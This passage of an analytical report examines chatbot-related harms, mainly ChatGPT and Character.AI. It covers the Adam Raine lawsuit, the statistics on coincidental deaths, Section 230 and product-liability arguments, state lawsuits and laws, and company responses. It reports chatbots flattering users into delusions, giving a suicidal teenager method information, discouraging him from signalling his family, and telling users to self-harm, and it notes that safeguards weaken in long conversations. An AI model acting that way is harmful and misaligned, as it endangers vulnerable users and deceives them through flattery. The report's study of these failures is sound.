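The Raines' figures on monitoring are more informative. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and the weekly number rose from two or three in December to more than 20 in April. The software gave the last photograph he sent a self-harm score of zero. The Raines say OpenAI was tracking a crisis in real time, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Both accounts could be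 true if the software scored messages but OpenAI had no process for acting on the scores.

The Raines blame several features for holding Adam's attention, including a memory that was on by default, a humanlike manner, flattery and constant offers to keep talking. Their most specific allegation is that OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm. They say ChatGPT originally refused to discuss it, but in May 2024 OpenAI told it to give users who raised the subject a space to feel heard, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April.

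The Raines see the new rules as a choice of engagement over safety. The rules would keep people talking, but they also have an ordinary clinical rationale. A flat refusal can leave someone in crisis feeling dismissed, and crisis line workers try to keep callers talking. The increase in use doesn't show what effect the rule change had, because a boy whose condition was getting worse might have written more under the old rules too. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy can't have contributed to his death, because it was released two weeks afterward, though he may have used the fairly sycophantic March version near the end of his life.

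In November 2025, OpenAI responded that Adam Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that he had also told ChatGPT he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. OpenAI says he described those pleas as ignored. The company attributed the harm partly to his "misuse" of the product. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and said the company was trying to find fault in everyone else, PC Gamer reports.

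In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI also objects that the family quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context". That is a fair reason to read the whole record, which OpenAI filed under seal and the family later chose to keep only partly sealed. But more context can't make every quoted reply harmless. A hundred referrals show that a safeguard worked some of the time, in chats that eventually passed 650 messages a day. His earlier suicidal thoughts put him among the people the safeguard is meant for. They weaken the claim that ChatGPT created the danger, but not the claim that it added to it.

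His case is now part of the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. In August 2026 the judge was still approving the lawyers who will lead it, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), so a trial may not start soon.

### Larger collections of cases

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Families are far more likely to contact a reporter about a death than about a milder crisis, so these numbers can't show how often such crises end in death.

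The Psychiatric Times article covers more kinds of harm but is less careful. It draws on a search of academic databases and news reports from November 2024 to July 2025, and it openly describes its results as anecdotal. It mixes real incidents with stress tests in which a researcher pretended to be a patient. It even lists Chail's plan to kill the Queen, a real incident in which he had a weapon, as a stress test.

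Doctors' records depend less on what reaches the news. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38, or about one in 1,400, whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The true share could be higher, since doctors may not ask about chatbots or write the answer down. It could also be lower, because a chatbot may add little to a delusion that a patient brings to it. Some notes described helpful uses, such as learning about an illness.

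The newest chats from Character.AI appear in a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general, who released previously redacted passages in October 2026. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes three examples from 2025. One chatbot insulted a user who was worried about their weight and told them to starve themselves. Another encouraged a user's thoughts of self-harm. In the third, a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a chatbot had told them to kill themselves. The circumstances and the users' ages are unclear, though the state says some were children. Oberoi tried to get similar replies in October 2026 and couldn't, which is mildly reassuring about the current product.

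These chats don't look like flattery, and a cruel character may have been following its user-written description. The email matters because it shows that at least one user had told the company about the problem.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in the same month and private plaintiffs filed five suits. One private suit is a proposed class action about children's data. The other four include the suit over Mathias Habib's death and suits by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, both now recovering, who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. Tech Justice Law says ChatGPT exploited Hill's longing to communicate with someone who had died. Pierre's patient had much the same wish, which suggests that grief can lead to these episodes, though two cases can't show how often it does.

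### How many deaths would coincide with chatbot use anyway?

With so many users, some people will die by suicide soon after using a chatbot even if chatbots have no effect at all. The World Health Organization's estimates imply that about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If they died at the world's average rate:

- 800 million × 9/100,000 = 72,000 deaths a year among weekly users
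- 72,000 × 1/7 ≈ 10,000 of them on a day when the person had used ChatGPT

The second line assumes that each person used ChatGPT only one day a week, so the real number would be higher. With today's 1.2 billion users, the totals would be 108,000 and about 15,000. Its users differ from the world's population in age and country, and these figures could easily be off by a third, but they would still be thousands of times larger than the number of deaths in the lawsuits.

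The fact that someone used ChatGPT on the day they died is almost no evidence against it, and the small number of lawsuits is no evidence that it is safe. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, that would mean 720 extra deaths a year among 800 million people, and most of the families might never read the chats. The Raines learned what their son had discussed only by searching his devices. If ChatGPT lowered the risk by 1%, there would be 720 fewer deaths a year, but prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits. The 30 students who credited Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts are a rare example of people reporting this kind of benefit.

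### What coincidence can't explain

Coincidence can't explain what ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine, even if it can explain why he had it open that night. A transcript can prove that a product gave a suicidal 16-year-old information about methods, or that it took part in sexual role-play with a 14-year-old. One authentic example refutes a claim that the safeguards always work. Long transcripts can also show the order of events, such as whether the user or the chatbot first raised a subject.

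Case reports and lawsuits rarely settle what would have happened otherwise. The strongest passage in either case is probably Adam's proposal to leave a sign for his family, which might well have brought help and which ChatGPT advised against. Even then, nobody can be sure that he would have left the sign or that anyone would have noticed it in time.

Setzer's last exchange is weaker evidence about the cause of his death, because he had announced his intention before the final reply. His journal and his attempts to get back online are better evidence that he had become dependent on the app, but they don't show how he would have been without it.

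The best sign that a chatbot contributed to a delusion is that the belief became more elaborate as the chatbot added to it. ChatGPT assessed the Toronto recruiter's formula and told him what to do about it, neither of which a diary could have done. But some people develop similar beliefs from books or television, so this shows that ChatGPT contributed, not that he would have stayed well without it.

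### Engagement design or another failed safeguard?

A harmful reply may have causes other than a company's wish to keep people talking. One way to sort the cases is by whether the problem was flattery and attachment, which can raise engagement, or the failure of a specific safeguard, such as a ban on sexual content for children, on encouraging violence or on dangerous medical advice. Fourteen of the cases above include some account of what the chatbot wrote.

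| What the reported replies involved | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery or attachment | The Toronto recruiter, Soelberg, Pierre's patient | 3 |
| Flattery or attachment, and another failed safeguard | Setzer, Raine, the Texas teenager, Chail, the woman who stopped her medication | 5 |
| Another failed safeguard | The three Kentucky chats, the 11-year-old, the man with bromide poisoning | 5 |
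| Unclear | Habib | 1 |

Flattery or attachment plays a part in eight of the fourteen cases, and some other safeguard failed in ten. The accounts are often one-sided and the cases aren't a random sample, so these counts can't be generalized to other users. Still, based on these counts, engagement design seems a poor explanation for the fourteen cases as a whole.

It may not even explain all eight. A model can learn to flatter from ordinary ratings, even if its developer sets no target for time spent. The recruiter's conversations took place after OpenAI had gone back to its March version of GPT-4o. OpenAI seems to have tolerated the flattery at that point for the sake of the model's technical gains. The companion apps are a clearer case because they sell attachment.

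The two causes also interact in long conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" as a chat goes on. The Raines cite OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-message tests but only 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. A design that keeps people talking for hours therefore gives a weak safeguard more chances to fail, even if the safeguard has nothing to do with engagement.

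Stricter limits on what a chatbot may tell a suicidal user would have blocked some of the worst replies in these records, and a company could adopt them without making its chatbot less friendly. These limits would not have helped the recruiter, whose chatbot gave him no forbidden information but kept telling him he was right.

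## How law and liability change the incentives

AI companies can tighten what a chatbot may tell a suicidal user without waiting for a court or legislature. Whether they have a financial reason to do so depends partly on what a failure costs them. In the earlier flattery example, that cost had to exceed $48 per subscriber before the company gave up flattery. American courts have let several important lawsuits proceed but have not yet reached a final ruling in them, and legislators have mostly required warnings and crisis plans. Neither courts nor legislators have done much about flattery so far.

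### Whose words are they?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites in the United States from most lawsuits over what their users post. To use this protection, a company must show that it runs an online service, that the lawsuit treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that the information came from somebody else, according to *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring on a case about Instagram. If a user posts a false rumour on X, all three are true, and X can usually get a lawsuit over the rumour dismissed.

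The third condition is a problem for chatbot companies, because OpenAI's own model generates ChatGPT's answers. According to Reason, Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, said in 2023 that "Section 230 will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates content. One counterargument is that nobody at the company chose the words, so the chatbot might count as a separate speaker. The law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out that immunity would leave libel victims with nobody to sue.

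Companion apps with user-written characters have a somewhat better argument for protection under Section 230. If a user describes a character as cruel and it insults someone, the app's maker can argue that the cruelty came from the user. That argument is less convincing when the model's output goes beyond the user's description. On X, Section 230 might cover a fake picture that someone made elsewhere and uploaded, but xAI's own model generated the pictures that Grok posted.

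Courts have mostly ruled on related uses of AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes a 2024 case in which X kept its protection even though it used AI to moderate posts. The same California federal court viewed Meta's AI tools for improving advertisements differently, and let lawsuits over those ads continue in 2024 and 2026. The 2026 ruling, *Bouck v. Meta*, came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and it doesn't bind other courts, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions. In 2024, a federal appeals court also denied TikTok protection for recommending a dangerous "challenge" video to a child based on her data.

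Courts have not settled whether Section 230 applies to chatbots. Stan (2026) goes too far in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* by writing that they have already rejected it. Two months later, Crowell & Moring still described its application to generative AI as a question without precedent. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports only that judges are growing reluctant to apply the protection at the start of a case.

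The companies have been careful about testing whether Section 230 protects them. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, the company could have invoked Section 230 but relied on ordinary libel law and won. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that OpenAI had no reason to risk a bad precedent in a case it could win anyway.

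In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability rather than an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the law, call this a major loss because the law's main benefit was that companies could get weak cases thrown out early. A company that can't do that has to pay for lawyers and experts and hand over internal documents long before a verdict, so it may settle a case it would have won.

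### Suing over the design

Plaintiffs can also avoid much of the argument over Section 230 by suing over how a chatbot works rather than what it says. Product liability law makes this attractive because a buyer injured by a defect, such as a ladder rung that snaps, usually doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

In May 2025, the judge in the Garcia case treated the Character.AI app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critique of the ruling by law professor Goldman, lists missing age checks and poor ways to report problems among the alleged defects. The judge also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as the maker of a component. Goldman worries that any company that supplies a model could then be liable for whatever its customers build. If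 he is right, OpenAI would have another reason to turn away companion apps, as it did after its experience with Replika.

In the Los Angeles cases against social networks, by contrast, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that the networks weren't products but let families sue for negligence, which requires proof of carelessness. Mekelburg's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* reports that she later explained that Section 230 doesn't block claims about design, as long as plaintiffs don't try "to hold the provider liable for allowing that content to exist". In three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, and that the company isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

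Free speech is the main objection to all these claims. Character.AI argued that American courts have consistently dismissed lawsuits blaming films, games or other media for a suicide or a killing, and that its users have a right to receive what its characters write. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* agrees that extensive precedent supports the first point. The Garcia judge let the company assert its users' free-speech rights, but wrote that she wasn't prepared to call a language model's output speech "at this stage". The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

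Goldman goes further, arguing that design choices are part of a company's expression and that nobody can describe a defect in a chatbot without describing what it says. He cites an Illinois court that dismissed claims about the game platform Roblox, reasoning that "addictive" seemed to be another word for engaging.

The reply is that free speech protects what a company says but not everything it does. The widow of a man killed at Florida State makes this argument against OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The argument works well for some features, since xAI could remove Grok's streaks and OpenAI could shrink the button that continues a chat without either company changing the text users read. Goldman also objected that the government can't force companies to check users' ages, but that objection is weaker, at least for sexual material,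 because the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law in June 2025 that requires such checks on pornographic sites.

Flattery is much harder to separate from speech, because a company can't make a chatbot less flattering without changing what it says. A court that held OpenAI liable because ChatGPT praised a foolish plan would come close to judging an opinion. A plaintiff could argue that the defect was in the training, such as rewarding thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update would be useful evidence. The coordinated cases in San Francisco may test that argument. Until then, design lawsuits probably give companies more reason to add age checks and drop streaks than to make their models less agreeable.

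Lawsuits also don't address harms that are small for each user. Ibrahim's study suggests that flattery might leave people slightly less satisfied with their social lives. Even if that happened to a hundred million people, no single user would have much of a case.

Liability can also discourage research. The judge in Garcia found that warnings from Google's employees made it plausible that Google knew the technology was dangerous. A company that studies how its chatbot affects users may produce evidence that can be used against it in court, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer that it not do the research.

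### What governments are suing over

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state blames ChatGPT for contributing to mass shootings and suicides, and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. A narrower claim, as JCOTS summarises it, is that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT in a way that made ordinary people believe it had clinical expertise. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots*, expects other plaintiffs to copy the lawsuit and legislators to take ideas from it, whether or not Florida wins.

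On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI that share lawyers and long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceptively calling its products safe. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. They present sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependence.

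That last claim is the closest any of these lawsuits comes to addressing engagement optimisation, but the case is mostly about advertising and data. OpenAI could answer a deception claim by promising less, without changing the model. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. The company could likewise fix that with a rule about professional titles.

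The claims against OpenAI closely resemble those over harm to teenagers on social networks that Meta settled with state attorneys general in August 2026. That settlement binds only Meta, so for other chatbot makers it is mainly a warning about cost. Stan puts verdicts over social media at $375 million by June. OpenAI, with revenue at an annual rate of about $50 billion, takes in that much in less than three days, but the same sum would ruin the maker of a small companion app.

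Grok has drawn lawsuits and investigations over images rather than attachment. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports that 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI in January 2026, demanding that it stop Grok from making sexual images of children and of people who hadn't consented. Canada widened an existing investigation and Japan opened one. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies in November.

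In Europe, regulators can fine X without proving that a particular person suffered harm. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The European Commission followed two weeks later under the Digital Services Act, which allows up to 6%. Because the maximum fines rise with revenue, a large company can't treat them as a minor expense, as it might a single verdict. The fines target illegal content and poor risk assessment, so they are better suited to Grok's pictures than to a companion chatbot that acts jealous.

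### Rules aimed at design

American legislators have been more active than the courts. JCOTS counts around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. A White House order had discouraged states from regulating AI heavily but made an exception for child safety, so several states concentrated on minors.

New York's and California's laws came first, and other states have copied California's. The table lists their main duties alongside those in four federal bills, with the bills' stages as of August 2026.

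| Rule | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Keep a protocol against producing suicide and self-harm content. For known minors, block sexually explicit material, disclose that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break every three hours. |
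| GUARD Act | Introduced in the Senate | Verify every companion user's age and bar minors from AI companions. |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Introduced in the House | Suggest a break to minors after three hours and refer users in crisis to hotlines. States could not legislate on the same matters. |
| KIDS Act | Passed by the House | Give minors crisis resources and a break reminder after three hours. Stop using their data for targeted ads. |
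| CHATBOT Act | Introduced in both chambers | Don't advertise a chatbot in a way that implies it has a professional licence. |

At the end of November, no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The advocacy group wants Congress to impose a duty of care, which would require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, and publish the results of safety tests.

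In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Snap, Meta and Grok's developer, to explain how they test AI companions and limit harm to children. The inquiry doesn't require them to change anything.

The three-hour break reminder is a weak limit on engagement. Even the heaviest tenth of Grok's users, who spend nearly two hours a day on it, would seldom reach three hours in one sitting. Those who do can dismiss the message, and a company can design the reminder so that continuing is the easiest choice, as ChatGPT's does.

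Crisis protocols are more valuable, since they address some of the worst replies in the case reports. But it is hard for outsiders to check whether they work. From July 2027 California will require companies to report how often they referred users to crisis services. A high number of referrals wouldn't show that a protocol works, since ChatGPT often directed Adam Raine to seek help, by OpenAI's count.

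JCOTS identifies other weaknesses. California's long list of exemptions could let mainstream chatbots escape the law, and nobody is assigned to define terms such as "reasonable efforts". Several groups that had backed SB 243 withdrew their support after legislators changed it at the industry's request. State attorneys general, who enforce most of these laws, are often understaffed.

Some proposals come closer to what the experiments tested. Many state bills would limit unpredictable, slot-machine-like rewards for minors. JCOTS recommends that Virginia require chatbots to remind all users to take a break every two hours and to make leaving a chat no harder than staying. The second rule would apply to the goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. The commission also wants chatbots to limit sycophancy by default and to offer romantic or sexual conversation only to people who create an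 account and opt in. These are recommendations so far, and legislators would still have to define "limited" sycophancy.

China's internet regulator addressed dependence more directly in draft rules on humanlike AI published in December 2025. The draft told companies not to design products to replace human contact or encourage addiction. Companies would have to look for signs of extreme emotion or dependence and intervene, remind users to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over a conversation if someone mentioned suicide. Because such signs are rare, a detector would interrupt many people who didn't need help. To run it, a company would also have to read everyone's most private conversations.

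### Did companies respond?

Companies have changed their products under pressure, but usually several kinds of pressure arrived together.

| Change | What came shortly before | Evidence on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta trained chatbots to avoid self-harm and romance with teenagers, August 2025 | The Reuters report on its chatbot rules | None known |
| OpenAI added parental controls, September 2025 | The Raine lawsuit | Limited outside tests |
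| Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | Lawsuits, the FTC inquiry and the GUARD Act | None known |
| xAI and X restricted images of real people, January 2026 | Worldwide publicity and the first investigations | Grok still fulfilled at least 1,526 requests weeks later |
| xAI said it would suspend features in Minnesota, 2026 | A state ban on AI "nudification" | None known |

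Minnesota offers the clearest evidence that a law changed a company's plans. xAI sued shortly before the state's ban on tools that turn pictures of people into fake nudes took effect on 1 August 2026. The company told the court that it would suspend features for users in the state because it feared fines (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). In September the judge refused to block the law, finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI is appealing.

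A company asking a judge to block a law has reason to stress how much the law will disrupt its business. Still, few explanations other than the law fit a change that xAI limited to one state and tied to fines. If xAI did suspend the features, researchers could compare Grok's use in Minnesota with its use in neighboring Wisconsin. That would help show whether looser image rules attract users, which January's download figures couldn't show.

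The cause of Character.AI's ban is less clear. The company kept serving teenagers for a year after Garcia sued, then announced the ban on 29 October 2025, the day after senators introduced the GUARD Act and less than two months after the FTC's orders. The lawsuits may have accumulated until the company could no longer ignore them, or the threat of a federal ban may have prompted the decision.

Meta made its first changes within weeks of a news report, before any court had ruled on its chatbots. It suspended teenagers' access to AI characters in January 2026, the month New Mexico's court filings became public. X also reacted to publicity first, limiting image generation to paying users three days before Ofcom opened its formal investigation. It announced tighter restrictions two days after the investigation opened.

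OpenAI's changes came soonest after a lawsuit. It announced parental controls about a week after Adam Raine's parents sued, and later began estimating users' ages. These measures are incomplete, since the age system has misclassified some minors as adults. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that in October 2026 Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. A test of the new version alone can't show whether it is safer than the old one.

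None of this evidence measures whether users became safer or less dependent. The companies already have some of the data needed, including how long teenagers spent on their products before and after each change.

### When the company runs out of money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company also told the court that high development costs had caused its failure. Settlements and the loss of its teenage customers must have hurt the business, but these statements don't show whether it would have survived without them.

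The bankruptcy is a warning to investors in companion apps, but it also shows that liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Character.AI owed more than $50 million, and Disney's opening bid of $20 million for a licence to its technology would cover at most 40% of that. A small company that expects to fail if it loses one big lawsuit has little reason to worry about losing more. Its founders may accept a risk that OpenAI or Google, with far more to lose, would refuse.

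Disney is also hiring much of the staff, so the technology will probably outlast the company that paid for its failures. Whether Disney builds a safer product will depend on how much it stands to lose, and its family brand gives it more to lose than that company had.

### The costs of stricter rules

Rules that keep people away from companion chatbots can remove benefits as well as risks. Some users credit Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts, and others get short-term relief from loneliness. A company that fears lawsuits might program its chatbot to end any conversation that mentions suicide, leaving the user alone at a bad moment. A duty to follow good clinical practice would prevent some of these cutoffs, but a jury considering a death may give little weight to the chatbot's sound reasons for continuing the conversation.

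Age checks reduce privacy for everyone who has to pass them. Under the GUARD Act, adults would have to prove their age before using an AI companion, so they could no longer talk to one anonymously. JCOTS warns that several state bills don't specify how companies should check ages and may lead them to collect more data about children. It proposes requiring accounts for intimate features and giving parents controls, without requiring a particular method of age checking. This approach protects privacy better but is easier for a determined teenager to get around.

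Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that teenagers may also move to apps with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. It points to the popularity of companion apps that allow romantic or sexual role-play, though popularity alone doesn't show that anyone switched because of stricter rules elsewhere. The group uses this risk to argue that the rules should bind every company. That would help with apps that have American owners and assets, but much less with a foreign app or a free model that a teenager runs at home.

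Character.AI's ban would be a good test of whether teenagers switch to other companion apps when one shuts them out. If their use of other companion apps rose after November 2025 by about as much as their use of Character.AI fell, the ban mostly moved them to those apps. If it rose by much less, many of them turned to other activities instead.
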